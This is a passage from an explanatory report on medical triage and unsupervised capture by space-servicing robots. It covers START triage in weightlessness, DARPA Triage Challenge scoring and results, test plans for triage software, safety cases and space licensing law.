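1. Ask everyone who can walk to go to a set place. These people are "minor", and someone checks them later.
2. Go to the nearest person who stayed behind and look for breathing. If there is none, tilt the head to open the airway. A person who then starts to breathe is "immediate". One who doesn't is "deceased", and the responder moves on.
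3. Count the breaths. Anyone taking more than 30 a minute is immediate.
4. Check the circulation. Anyone with no pulse at the wrist, or whose fingertip takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after a squeeze, is immediate.
5. Give a simple order, such as "squeeze my hand". Anyone who can't follow it is immediate, and everyone else is "delayed".

The responder stops at the first check that rates someone as immediate, and treats only blocked airways and heavy bleeding during the checks. The second step is harsh because help is scarce. With two medics and 30 casualties, several people could die while a medic spends ten minutes trying to revive one. The rating therefore depends on how much help is available as well as on the patient's condition.

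### What changes in a spacecraft

Most of the START checks mean something different in weightlessness. The replacements in this table are suggestions that would need trials of their own.

| Check | How it can mislead in orbit | Possible replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | A person with two broken legs can cross a cabin by pulling on a rail | Ask for a short task, such as fastening a strap |
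| Breathing rate | Carbon dioxide in the cabin can make the whole crew breathe fast | Compare the rate with crewmates' rates and the air sensors |
| Pulse and skin colour | Body fluid shifts towards the head, blood volume falls within days, and a cold cabin slows the return of colour | Compare with the person's own record from earlier in the flight |
| Following an order | A helmet or fan noise can drown out the words | Repeat the order by text or gesture |
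| Visible bleeding | Blood can cling to the wound instead of pooling, and a suit can hide it | Have a crewmate look under the clothing |

There are also far fewer patients. In the earlier example of a drifting capsule with three people inside, nobody needs to give up on a casualty after a few seconds to reach the next one. If the air is bad, START may rate all three as immediate, which would be correct but useless because they need clean air.

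On the other hand, the crew can't send for more supplies, and the only person with medical training may be the patient. Advice from Earth may also come too late. With the Mars delays given earlier, a question and its answer can take 48 minutes, while someone with a severed artery may bleed to death in about five.

The cameras on a servicer outside the capsule show only the hull. Until somebody opens a hatch, the servicer depends on cabin cameras, wearable sensors and voice contact with the crew, all of which may have failed along with the capsule.

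### The medical return of January 2026

Evacuating a patient from orbit is possible but can cut a whole crew's mission short. On 8 January 2026, NASA announced that it would bring the four members of Crew-11 home from the International Space Station about a month early because one of them had a medical problem. Their capsule splashed down off California a week later. It was the first medical evacuation in the station's 25 years of continuous occupation. NASA described the patient as stable and said the station lacked the equipment for a full diagnosis. Crew member Mike Fincke later identified himself as the patient.

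All four had to leave because they shared one capsule, and only three people remained to run the station. A false alarm that led to the same decision would have been just as disruptive. This is a reason to judge whether a person needs urgent care separately from whether the crew must leave, and to require stronger evidence for evacuation.

The case is also a rough check on medical forecasting. James Polk, NASA's chief health and medical officer, said the agency's models had predicted an evacuation about once every three years. At that rate, the chance of having none in 25 years would be about 1 in 4,000. The models probably overestimated how often people would fall seriously ill, or underestimated how much a crew and its doctors could treat on board.

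### Five jobs that need separate evidence

"Medical triage" by a robot can mean several jobs, and doing one well says little about the others.

| Job | A dangerous mistake | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a casualty | Missing someone behind a loose panel | Searches of test cabins where the testers know everyone's position |
| Measuring vital signs | Reporting "no pulse" when the camera has lost the face | Comparison with sensors attached to the body |
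| Ranking urgency | Rating internal bleeding as non-urgent | Comparison with clinicians' ratings and with what later happened to the patients |
| Advising treatment | Recommending a drug that the craft doesn't carry | Clinicians' marks on complete cases, then trials with crews acting on the advice |
| Withholding care | Giving up on someone who would have survived | Outcomes of similar patients who received full care |

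*Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* (Hughes, 2025) describes a team of drones and ground robots that finds casualties and assesses their vital signs, injury severity and mental status as separate tasks, then combines the results for medics. Errors accumulate across these steps. If a system finds 95 per cent of casualties, gets usable measurements for 95 per cent of those and rates 95 per cent of the remainder correctly, only about 86 per cent of all casualties are rated correctly.

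### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The largest public test of the first three jobs was a three-year DARPA contest on Earth, in which drones and ground robots searched staged disasters full of actors and manikins. Jeremy Pamplin, a retired army doctor who managed the programme, reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge* that the courses grew from between 9 and 18 casualties in 2024 to as many as 50 in the final.

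#### The 2025 event

The second event, held in Perry, Georgia, simulated the crash of a C-130 transport aircraft and an ambush at night, with smoke and darkness to confuse the sensors. As DARPA's *Systems Competition* sets out, a robot could earn 25 points for its first report on a casualty, before bonuses for speed:

- 5 for the location
- 4 for saying correctly whether there was severe bleeding, and 4 for breathing trouble
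- 1 each for heart rate and breathing rate
- 4 for injuries in four parts of the body
- 6 for alertness, judged from the eyes, speech and movement

A robot lost 2 points for a wrong answer about bleeding, whether it missed a real haemorrhage or reported one that didn't exist, even though a missed haemorrhage can be fatal and a false report wastes a medic's time.

| Team | Total | Scores on the two courses |
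| --- | --- | --- |
| DART (Battelle) | 728 | 536 and 192 |
| RoboScout | 630 | 383 and 247 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 546 | 267 and 279 |
| PRONTO | 483 | 321 and 162 |
| UAS-DTU | 387 | 109 and 278 |

Four other teams scored between 0 and 357. The top team, DART, came from the research organisation Battelle and is unrelated to NASA's spacecraft of the same name. Only self-funded teams could win prize money that year, so Coordinated Robotics took the first prize of $300,000 and UAS-DTU the second of $150,000 (DARPA, 2025).

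The difference between each team's scores on the two courses is more informative than the ranking. Battelle's team scored nearly three times as much on one course as on the other, and UAS-DTU did the reverse, so a difference in available points can't fully explain the gap. A system that does well in one kind of disaster may do badly in another, even with the same robots in the same week.

#### How the final worked

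The final ran from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in Texas. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) divided it into four "gates", each testing one skill, and a lane where robots worked with human medics.

| Course | Task | Basis of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate 1 | Find casualties within 15 minutes | Number found and how early, less a penalty for false reports |
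| Gate 2 | Rate casualties at known positions within 5 minutes | Number rated correctly and how early, less a penalty for wrong ratings |
| Gate 3 | Identify injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation | Share correct, with no reward for speed |
| Gate 4 | Measure heart and breathing rates from a distance | Share within 5 beats or 3 breaths a minute of the true value |
| Teaming lane | Help medics to find, treat and evacuate people | Five measures combined, plus a bonus for autonomy |

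For Gate 1, the score was

S = 100 × Σ(Lᵢ − 0.5Kᵢ) / (CT)

where C is the number of casualties and T the number of five-second intervals in the run. Lᵢ is the number of casualties found by the end of interval i, and Kᵢ the number of false reports by then. Suppose a team finds all 20 casualties exactly 5 minutes into the 15-minute run. They count for two-thirds of the intervals, so the team scores 67. If it also makes four false reports at that moment, the score falls to 60.

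Gate 2 used the same formula, with correct ratings in place of L and wrong ones in place of K. The robot chose between urgent bleeding, urgent airway trouble, non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, and deceased. A right answer gained 1 point per interval, a wrong one lost half a point, and no answer scored zero, so a team would gain on average by answering whenever it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. In Gate 3, a missing answer about alertness or evacuation counted the same as a wrong one, so a guess could only help. These rules are reasonable for a contest, but they reward guessing, and a crew needs a robot not to guess when it can't tell whether someone is alive.

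In the teaming lane, the robots started 10 minutes before the medics arrived. Finding casualties quickly and rating them quickly each counted for 25 per cent of the score, and the share of severely injured people treated in time counted for 20 per cent. Correct evacuation priorities and the choice of people for the first vehicles counted for 15 per cent each. Some casualties got worse during the run and "died" at set times if no medic reached them.

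#### Who won, and what the robots did

RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize for the teaming lane, and Battelle's team won $500,000 as runner-up. DARPA awarded UAS-DTU $300,000 and Guardian Angel $150,000 for the best overall scores on the gates among self-funded teams. Battelle's team was not the best at helping medics, even though it won the individual prizes for three of the four separate skills: finding, rapid triage and trauma assessment. RoboScout won the fourth, for vital signs.

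RoboScout used its own drones and three four-legged robots. A camera on each ground robot estimated heart rate from slight changes in the colour of the face, and a 3D camera tracked chest movement to count breaths. The findings appeared as coloured pins on the medics' tablets (Herschbach, 2026).

UA.News' *W USA zespół uniwersytecki wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie agencji obronnej* reports three further findings, which it credits to Ars Technica. DARPA's list of winners has no figures to confirm them.

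RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. Part of this advantage came from the robots' 10-minute head start, and finding casualties doesn't show that the robots rated them correctly.

Second, the team steered its robots by hand for almost 40 per cent of each run, although they could operate autonomously. This closely matches the scoring rules, which gave a 15-point bonus to teams whose robots stayed autonomous for at least 60 per cent of the time and nothing more for exceeding that. DARPA allowed people to steer the robots but barred them from any part of the triage, including marking a casualty on an image or confirming a proposed rating.

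The third finding is Pamplin's caution that the teams' models still need checking on data from real trauma patients, because they had trained mostly in simulated conditions. Chest straps supplied the true heart and breathing rates, so the contest could test whether a robot measured a pulse accurately. It's much harder to test whether the robot would recognise the pulse of someone bleeding to death, because the actors playing casualties have healthy hearts.

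UA.News also reports that RoboScout spotted three casualties who at first seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding. A crew would most want help with cases like these, but three staged cases can't establish a detection rate.

#### Results from real patients

A parallel contest used records from real trauma patients, about 6,000 of them by 2025. Software had to predict, at least five minutes ahead, which life-saving treatments each patient would need. DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* required prize-winning teams to beat a baseline program and pass set thresholds for sensitivity, specificity and warning time. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition that a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it that the test clears.

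The table shows how many of the nine teams in 2025 passed each of two levels of balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The "full records" included injuries, laboratory results, procedures and drugs.

| Treatment to predict | Vital signs only: over 70% | Vital signs only: over 80% | Full records: over 70% | Full records: over 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood products | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
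| Airway and breathing support | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Brain-injury drugs and procedures | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Damage-control procedures | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Chest decompression | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Bleeding control | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A servicer may receive only vital signs. With these alone, no team passed 80 per cent on five of the six treatments. The 2026 winners, Disruptors and OCA-SENTINEL, had more than 8,000 cases available and may have done better.

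#### A robot that can't touch the patient

DARPA's robots had to stay at least 2 m from casualties and could not touch them, so they couldn't perform START's second step, opening the airway. Someone whose tongue blocks the throat may lie still and not breathe until a medic tilts the head. START would rate that person as immediate, but before anyone helps, the same person fits DARPA's definition of "deceased", which was no visible breathing and no response.

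The contest's other definitions show that the correct rating depends on its purpose. An unconscious casualty who breathes quietly and has no visible bleeding is immediate under START. The same casualty is non-urgent in DARPA's first-pass scheme, because that scheme is for finding bleeding and airway problems that medics can treat within minutes, but has the highest priority in DARPA's evacuation scheme.

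Clothing can also hide wounds. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a RoboScout rehearsal in which a medic cut away the clothes of a manikin with a severed arm to apply a tourniquet, and blood burst from a second wound in the thigh. A pressure suit would hide such a wound even better.

### Medical advice for crews

NASA and Google have worked on a Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which takes speech, text and images and is meant to advise a crew member on diagnosing and treating a patient when no doctor is available. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that three doctors, one of them an astronaut, had graded it on three staged cases. The test was modelled on medical schools' practical exams, with marks for taking a history, reasoning and planning treatment.

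| Case | Doctors' estimate that the diagnosis and plan were correct |
| --- | --- |
| Ankle injury | 88% |
| Ear pain | 80% |
| Pain in the side | 74% |

These percentages are scores on three cases, so they don't mean that the assistant would treat 74 or 88 patients in 100 correctly. It scored lowest on a complaint that matters in orbit, where bone loss raises the risk of kidney stones. Each case also had only one patient, so the assistant never had to choose between patients.

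In a harder trial, groups of people with an astronaut's medical training would treat an actor playing the patient, using only the equipment a spacecraft carries and with no link to the ground. Half the groups would have the assistant and half would not. A good plan is useless if the crew can't carry it out, and only a trial like this would show whether they can.

### What the error rates mean

A triage program with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 85 per cent would have a balanced accuracy of 87.5 per cent, higher than nearly all the 2025 entries achieved, though they performed a different task. The usefulness of its alarms would depend on what proportion of people need urgent care.

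| | 100 people, 20 urgent | 1,000 people, 20 urgent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent people detected | 18 | 18 |
| Urgent people missed | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 12 | 147 |
| Alarms that are right | 18 of 30, or 60% | 18 of 165, or 11% |

The first column could describe a bad accident, while the second is closer to routine monitoring, if each "person" stands for one check of a mostly healthy crew. A program that performed well in disaster drills could still raise so many false alarms on an ordinary flight that the crew would switch it off.

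Under-triage is the same in both columns, at 10 per cent of urgent people. Over-triage can mean the share of non-urgent people rated as urgent, which is 15 per cent in both columns. But trauma centres often use the term for the share of urgent ratings that are wrong, which is 40 per cent in the first column and 89 per cent in the second. An over-triage limit in a contract is therefore of little use unless the contract says which definition applies.

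If a triage program detects 90 per cent of urgent cases and its errors are independent, the chance that it detects all three urgent people in a capsule is 0.9³, or 73 per cent. In more than a quarter of such accidents, it would wrongly classify at least one of them as able to wait.

### A verification plan

Testers first need a reference standard, the correct answers against which they mark the program. For ranking, a panel of doctors could rate each case without seeing the program's answer. But doctors disagree, and they can all be wrong about a hidden bleed, so the testers should also record whether each patient went on to need a life-saving treatment within a set time, as DARPA's data contest did. Where the panel and the outcome conflict, the outcome is the better guide, unless treatment changed it.

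An upper limit of 5 per cent is a sensible starting point for under-triage, since US trauma systems commonly use it when choosing which patients go to a major trauma centre. Under the zero-failure formula from the last section, the program must rate 59 urgent patients without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its under-triage rate is below 5 per cent. If a fifth of the patients are urgent, the testers need about 295 patients in all.

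A program that misses 10 per cent of urgent patients would pass this test only about once in 500 attempts, but a good one that misses 2 per cent would fail about 70 per cent of the time. To fail fewer good programs, testers can plan for 93 urgent patients and allow one miss, or 124 and allow two. They should count bleeding, airway and head injuries separately, because 59 successes with bleeding don't show how well the program handles head injuries.

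The over-triage limit can be looser for a crew of three than for a crowd, if the only result is that a crewmate checks someone sooner. It should be much stricter for any alarm that uses up the last dose of a drug or starts an evacuation.

DARPA required at least 60 per cent accuracy for a rapid-triage prize. That is a fair minimum for encouraging new work, but a team could reach it while missing many of the urgent cases.

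#### Losing sensors and meeting unfamiliar patients

Testers should remove the sensors one at a time, then in pairs. Above all, they should check whether the program treats a missing signal as a missing life sign.

| What the testers do | Acceptable result | Unacceptable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cover the camera that watches the face | "Heart rate unknown" | "No pulse" |
| Put a stiff suit on the patient | "Breathing unknown" | "Not breathing" |
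| Play loud fan noise | "Speech not testable" | "Unresponsive" |
| Freeze the data from a wearable sensor | An alarm about old data | "Stable" |

Even an accurate sensor can put a patient in the wrong triage category when a reading is near a cut-off. In Gate 4, a robot could report 29 breaths a minute for someone taking 32 and still count as correct. Under START's 30-breath rule, that error could move the patient from immediate to delayed. Near any cut-off, the program should use the end of the measurement's error range that gives the more urgent category.

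The next group of tests requires patients unlike those in the training data, such as astronauts. A very fit person with a resting heart rate of 50 beats per minute may reach 90, which is normal for most people, while losing a lot of blood. Skin tone can affect cameras that measure pulse from colour, and drugs for high blood pressure can keep the heart rate down during bleeding. Weightlessness causes further changes, and there is no large dataset of trauma patients in orbit. Engineers can record each crew member's normal readings in flight, but these cover only the person's healthy state.

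#### "Unknown" and reassessment

DARPA let robots report that alertness was "not testable", but offered no such option for its five first-pass ratings. A crew's triage program needs an "unknown" option for such ratings. It should place anyone rated "unknown" ahead of everyone with a confirmed non-urgent rating and request a simple check, such as having a crewmate feel for a pulse at the neck.

Testers should count an "unknown" for an urgent patient as a miss unless the prompt gets that patient help in time. Otherwise a developer could reach 59 out of 59 by having the program answer "unknown" in every hard case. Too many unknowns also make the program useless, so the plan should cap them, perhaps at 10 per cent with all sensors working (an assumed value).

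Patients' conditions change, so their triage ratings can go out of date. In DARPA's definitions, severe bleeding needs treatment within five minutes and airway trouble within ten, so a check every 15 minutes could miss either one entirely. When there are few patients, the program can monitor them all continuously. Testers should include patients who seem well and then collapse, and others who recover after treatment, and measure how long the program takes to change each rating. A fixed reading of each patient, as in Gate 2, can't test how quickly the program responds to these changes.

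For a servicer, testers should then repeat the whole sequence with the real equipment, from a cabin camera through a damaged capsule's radio to the rescuer's computer. Parabolic flights could show whether the sensors still track a floating person, but they give only about 20 seconds of weightlessness at a time, which is too short to show how a patient's condition develops.

### Should a machine assign the lowest priority?

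"Lowest priority" can describe a person with a sprained wrist who can wait, or a person whom responders judge dead or beyond help. DARPA's evacuation scale gave both the number 4, so it did not penalize a robot for confusing them. A machine that keeps checking a person can reasonably decide that they can wait. The dispute is over whether it should judge someone dead or beyond help when no clinician can be reached.

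The argument for allowing autonomous triage starts from scarcity. Suppose two people need oxygen and the capsule has enough for one. Sharing it may kill both, and if nobody decides, who survives is left to chance. At Mars, the crew can't wait for a doctor to decide, and the crewmate who would otherwise choose may be injured, short of oxygen and a close friend of one of the patients. A program would at least apply the rule that the crew accepted before launch in the same way to everyone.

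A triage program that relies only on cameras may classify a patient with a blocked airway as dead. Showing that it makes this mistake in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases would require testing it on 2,995 living patients who appear dead, without one error, which is impractical. Errors in use would also be hard to detect, because a patient wrongly classified as dead would get no care and probably die, and the record would then appear to confirm the classification.

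Tests also cannot settle whether a patient's chance of survival is too small to justify using the last oxygen, even if medical data show that one patient has a 10 per cent chance and the other 60 per cent. DARPA's In the Moment programme, which Pamplin lists among related work, studies whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI whose choices match their own values. Their willingness matters, but they may also trust a program that is wrong.

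The oxygen case is the strongest one for autonomous triage, but even there the program only has to rank the patients, without declaring anyone beyond help. If the supply lasts longer than expected, or the first patient dies, the second is still eligible for treatment. Critics could fairly reply that when the oxygen runs out, being second is the same as being abandoned. The crew and their doctors need to agree on a rule for that case before the flight, because the program shouldn't generate one during it.

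A defensible limit would let the program rank people for treatment but never end their care. It would also bar the program from recording a death while someone aboard can open an airway and feel for a pulse. If nobody aboard can do that and the servicer can only tow the capsule, declaring a passenger dead wouldn't help the rescue, so the servicer should leave the rating at "unknown" and keep towing as if everyone were alive.

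## Deciding whether to release the robot from supervision

Before a servicer can act alone, someone has to decide which test results matter for the action in question and whether they are good enough. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power often set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A safety case for the last 10 metres

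A safety claim must name the action, the software, the target and the conditions, because "the servicer is safe" is too vague to check. With assumed values, the claim might read: "Using software version 6, this servicer may close the last 10 m to this dead satellite and grip its launch-adapter ring without further permission, with less than a 1 per cent chance of a collision that creates debris. The satellite must be turning at no more than 2 degrees per second, and the approval expires after 24 hours."

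The argument breaks this claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and each piece of evidence relies on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Withdraw approval if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The servicer measures the target's pose accurately enough | Errors measured at the hold point against a second sensor | The light stays similar until contact | The sensors disagree, or the Sun's angle leaves the tested range |
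| No command takes the servicer past the point where it can stop or retreat | A proof of the run-time monitor, and tests on the flight processor | The thrusters brake at least as hard as the proof assumes | A test burn gives less thrust |
| No single failed part causes a collision | Fault-injection results for every part on the hazard list | The main and backup systems share no weakness | Engineers find a shared switch, sensor or program |
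| The grip doesn't break either craft | Contact tests, and close-up pictures of the ring | The ring is as strong as the drawings indicate | New pictures show a crack or a loose panel |
| The servicer declines to grip when it should | Trial decisions compared with those of operators | The operators judged correctly | The servicer approves a step that operators would have refused |

The team also has to divide the 1 per cent between the five claims, which leaves an average of 0.2 per cent each. If it supports each limit with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong could be as high as 25 per cent, so the overall case can be less convincing than any single test.

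The assumptions in a safety case deserve the most attention. Suppose DART's team had written one claiming that collision avoidance would move the craft away if navigation went wrong. Tests of the avoidance manoeuvre would have looked like good evidence, but a reviewer who asked what the claim assumed would have found that collision avoidance relied on the same data as navigation.

People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. People assessing a servicer that has completed ten captures without incident could make the same assumption.

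### Who should judge it

The builder has to write most of the safety case because nobody else knows the servicer well enough. But the builder shouldn't be the only judge of it, because its engineers may all share a mistaken belief, as most of DART's team did about the GPS velocity reading, and its managers lose money when a launch slips.

An independent reviewer needs access to the raw test data, enough time to rerun some of the tests, and the power to refuse release. Engineers from a second company could check the monitor, as happened with ATV. The target's owner should check the assumptions about its satellite, and the operators giving up their veto should say which approaches worry them. For a rescue, at least one reviewer should represent the crew. An outside signature isn't enough by itself; Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that company too.

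LINK had some outside scrutiny. NASA (2026) reports that its Swift staff worked with Katalyst on milestones and approval steps, and that the agency's Engineering and Safety Center advised both groups during integration and testing. NASA was independent of the builder, but it owned the telescope and wanted the attempt to go ahead. *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets* quotes John Van Eepoel, a NASA manager on the mission, as saying afterwards that "it was never a question of should we". That is a good attitude for a project team in a hurry, but a reviewer still has to ask whether the mission should go ahead.

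### Which documents bind

| Document | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- |
| Space treaties | The countries that joined them, which pass duties on to companies through national law |
| National licence | The company that holds it |
| Contract | The parties that signed it, but nobody whose satellite happens to be nearby |
| Agency guidelines, such as ESA's | Missions whose contract or licence requires them; for everyone else they are advice |
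| ISO 24330 | Nobody, unless a contract, licence or law requires it |

*Space systems* (2022), usually called ISO 24330, is the top-level international standard for servicing. An industry group that began with 26 companies wrote the first drafts. Companies may choose whether to adopt the standard, although its frequent use of "shall" can make it look like law.

Some of ISO's servicing requirements would still improve a safety case. Servicing companies must plan for the consequences of a collision, cover the risk of damage to others through insurance or other means, and have a procedure for promptly telling the public about mishaps that could affect others. If a servicer extends a satellite's life, the owner must check that the satellite will meet ISO's debris standard throughout the extra years, even if it was built before that standard existed. The servicing requirements apply to crewed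 missions only in principle, because ISO derived them from robotic missions, so a rescue service would need stricter rules from elsewhere.

### Licensing in late 2026

#### United States

No single US licence covers servicing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launch and re-entry, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio use and applies debris rules, and the Department of Commerce licenses remote sensing. The Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space. *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) describes how successive administrations and Congresses have failed to agree on who should do this for newer activities.

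The FCC adopted new rules, Part 100, on 22 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Ground Control To Major Reform* (2026), the rules include a licence category that can cover servicing and proximity operations. Applicants must certify that others can track the craft, register with an approved tracking service at least 30 days before launch, and share the craft's predicted path, with its uncertainty, before manoeuvres. The FCC will presume that applications that meet its rules are in the public interest. These duties help other operators avoid the craft, but a company could apparently meet them without an outsider examining the software that controls when the robot grips.

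The Department of Commerce is trying to fill the gap with a Space Commerce Certification, for which several agencies would review one application together. The Office of Space Commerce announced its first pilot group and published a draft application form in November (Office of Space Commerce, *Space Commerce Certification*, 2026). The pilot is voluntary, and its certificates have no direct legal effect (Mondaq, *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations*, 2026).

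A certificate could matter more later. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes ‘Space Commerce Certification’ Process* (2026) reports that, under the March 2026 proposal, the FCC could waive its own debris rules for certified operators. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised a "presumption of approval". That presumption may suit a craft that makes crystals in orbit, but for unsupervised gripping the company should have to justify approval. Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) also raises a legal objection: by calling the scheme voluntary, the Commerce Department appears to avoid the public process that federal rules normally go through.

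#### European Union

The EU Space Act is still a proposal. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that the European Parliament's industry committee backed it on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and supported opening negotiations with the member states. Until it becomes law, operators depend on national rules, such as France's space operations law of 2008.

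According to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026), one of the committee's changes would treat certain applications as approved if the authority missed its deadline, with some exceptions. Companies need predictable dates, but an authority that is short of specialists is most likely to run late on unusual applications, so unsupervised capture should be one of the exceptions.

#### United Kingdom and Japan

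The UK and Japan license spacecraft operators under general space laws. In the UK, the Civil Aviation Authority grants licences under the Space Industry Act 2018 for activities carried out from the UK, and under the Outer Space Act 1986 for British companies operating from abroad. Japan's Space Activities Act of 2016 requires a licence to control a spacecraft from a ground station in Japan. Japan's Cabinet Office added guidelines for servicing craft in 2021, so applicants there have a better idea of what the government will ask. Both governments have been reviewing their rules, so applicants should check for amendments.

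None of these systems appears to set a numerical standard for letting a robot grip without permission, so whoever writes the safety case has to propose one and defend it.

### Touching someone else's spacecraft

A salvage company needs the owner's agreement before its robot touches another country's satellite, and should also get the approval of the country that registered it. A licence from the company's own government isn't enough. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the registering country keeps jurisdiction and control over a satellite in space, and the owner still owns it. This also applies to satellites that have stopped working and to pieces that have broken off. LINK avoided most of this difficulty because Swift belonged to the US government, which had hired the company. Similarly, ADRAS-J was a Japanese craft inspecting a Japanese rocket stage.

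The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out when a launching state must pay for damage caused by its space object. A launching state can be the country that launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the site. It must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if no one was careless. For damage in orbit, it pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. The convention doesn't define fault, and no claim has tested the rule for orbit. The best-known claim, over a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris across Canada in 1978, concerned damage on the ground.

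If a servicer acting alone misjudged a tumble and broke another country's satellite, the lawyers would probably argue about whether it was careless to let the servicer act alone, so the safety case would be important evidence for either side. A claimant could also cite ISO 24330 as the normal standard of care, even if the company had never adopted it. If both craft come from the same country, the Liability Convention doesn't apply to the owner's claim, and the contract and national law decide who pays.

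The Rescue Agreement of 1968 mostly covers crews who have come down. A country must do all it can to rescue a crew that lands in its territory. If a crew comes down on the high seas or anywhere else outside national territory, countries "in a position to do so" must help with search and rescue if necessary. The agreement uses the word "alighted", which fits a landing much better than a capsule drifting in orbit. Joanne Wheeler, a space lawyer quoted by Aerospace America in 2021, thought rescue needed another look now that companies and tourists fly. The Outer Space Treaty requires astronauts to help each other in space, but that duty is no use to a crew if nobody has a craft that can reach them. Under the Rescue Agreement, a country that recovers another's space object must also return it on request.

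Salvage at sea works quite differently.

| Question | At sea | In orbit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May a rescuer start without the owner's consent? | Often, unless the owner or captain reasonably forbids it | There is no general right to do so |
| Who pays for saved property? | The owner owes a reward for success, up to the value saved | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |
| Can an owner lose an abandoned craft? | In some countries a finder can claim it | No treaty provides for this |
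| Must anyone save lives? | A captain must help people in danger if this doesn't seriously endanger the ship or those aboard | Countries have limited duties, and none has to keep a rescue craft ready |

A right of salvage would encourage companies to clear dead satellites, but it would also let a company, or a country acting through one, seize a satellite by declaring it abandoned. A better solution is for owners to agree before launch that approved servicers may remove their satellites after, say, a year of silence.

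### Does a doomed target justify a lower bar?

If a satellite is about to burn up, a failed rescue seems to do little harm. NASA defended the Swift attempt on these grounds. It said all decisions about risk depended on the prediction that Swift would reach the point of no return in autumn 2026. When the agency gave up on the capture, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said NASA should "take smart risks when the potential return is worth it" (NASA). The head of its astrophysics division said the lessons would be worthwhile whether or not the rescue succeeded.

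The financial side of the argument is easy to check. If C is the cost of the attempt, V the value of a saved target and H the expected harm to others, the attempt breaks even when the chance of success is

p = (C + H) / V

If C is LINK's $30 million contract, V is Swift's $364 million price and H is zero, the break-even probability p is about 8 per cent, so a rescue with a 10 per cent chance of success was worth trying.

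But Swift's original price doesn't measure the value of its remaining years. It was 21 years old, had been designed to last two, and might have failed for another reason soon after a boost. A replacement, though, might cost more than Swift did. The table shows how much the answer depends on V and H. Its lower target values and billion-dollar harm are assumptions.

| Value of the saved target | No harm to others | 1% chance of a billion-dollar harm | 5% chance of a billion-dollar harm |
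| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $364 million | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| $100 million | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| $60 million | 50% | 67% | Never breaks even |

Counting the lessons learned, as NASA does, lowers the break-even chance of success. If the mission would have produced 15 million dollars' worth of knowledge whether or not it succeeded, the break-even chance for the 100-million-dollar target with no harm to others would be 15 per cent instead of 30. Counting lessons is fair, but almost any failure teaches something, so the team should put a value on them before launch. There were also losses outside the contract, including about six months of observations.

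The bigger problem is that p is hard to estimate. Nobody had ever gripped a satellite like Swift with a robot like LINK, so a defensible estimate might have been anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent. The calculation can rule out a clearly bad attempt, but it is little help in telling a reasonable one from a poor one.

Nautilus raises the main objection that a failed rescuer can become another problem. LINK caused little trouble because it was far from Swift and so low that drag soon removed it from orbit. A servicer that failed at 800 km could stay in orbit for many decades, and one in geosynchronous orbit would stay there indefinitely. A collision can also throw fragments into higher orbits, where crews may be living.

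A lower safety standard is justified for the target and the servicer when the target would otherwise be lost, because their owners have agreed to the risk. It isn't justified for anyone else, so a rescue shouldn't put other people in more danger than leaving the target alone would. Leaving a target alone also carries risk. Swift, for example, was going to fall uncontrolled anyway.

### A crew who will die without help

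The case for accepting more risk is much stronger when the target is a capsule with a dying crew, because the robot should then be compared with the best rescue available.

Suppose a servicer is ready to capture the earlier capsule, with three people and 30 hours of air, but its link has failed. An unsupervised capture now would give the crew a 70 per cent chance of surviving. Waiting for the link would raise the chance of a successful capture to 85 per cent, but the crew might die first. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, their overall chance of surviving is 0.7 × 0.85, or about 60 per cent, so the servicer should go now. If it is only 10 per cent, waiting gives them about a 77 per cent chance and is the better choice. The two options are equal when the chance of dying during the wait is about 18 per cent. These figures are assumed, and in a real emergency they would be rough, but they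 show that the estimate of the remaining air can matter as much as the estimate of the robot's reliability.

| Requirement | In a life-or-death rescue |
| --- | --- |
| Three controls against a collision | Accept two if no better servicer can arrive in time |
| The full number of test approaches | Accept fewer, with a written list of what is missing |
| Long holds and repeated inspections | Shorten them in the order agreed before launch |
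| Saving the servicer for later work | Give this up |
| A collision monitor with its own sensor | Keep, because its main purpose is to protect the crew |
| Force limits, and no gripping on the cabin wall | Keep |
| No release or disposal burn with people aboard | Keep |
| Authenticated commands | Keep |
| Limits on the danger to other crews and people on the ground | Keep |

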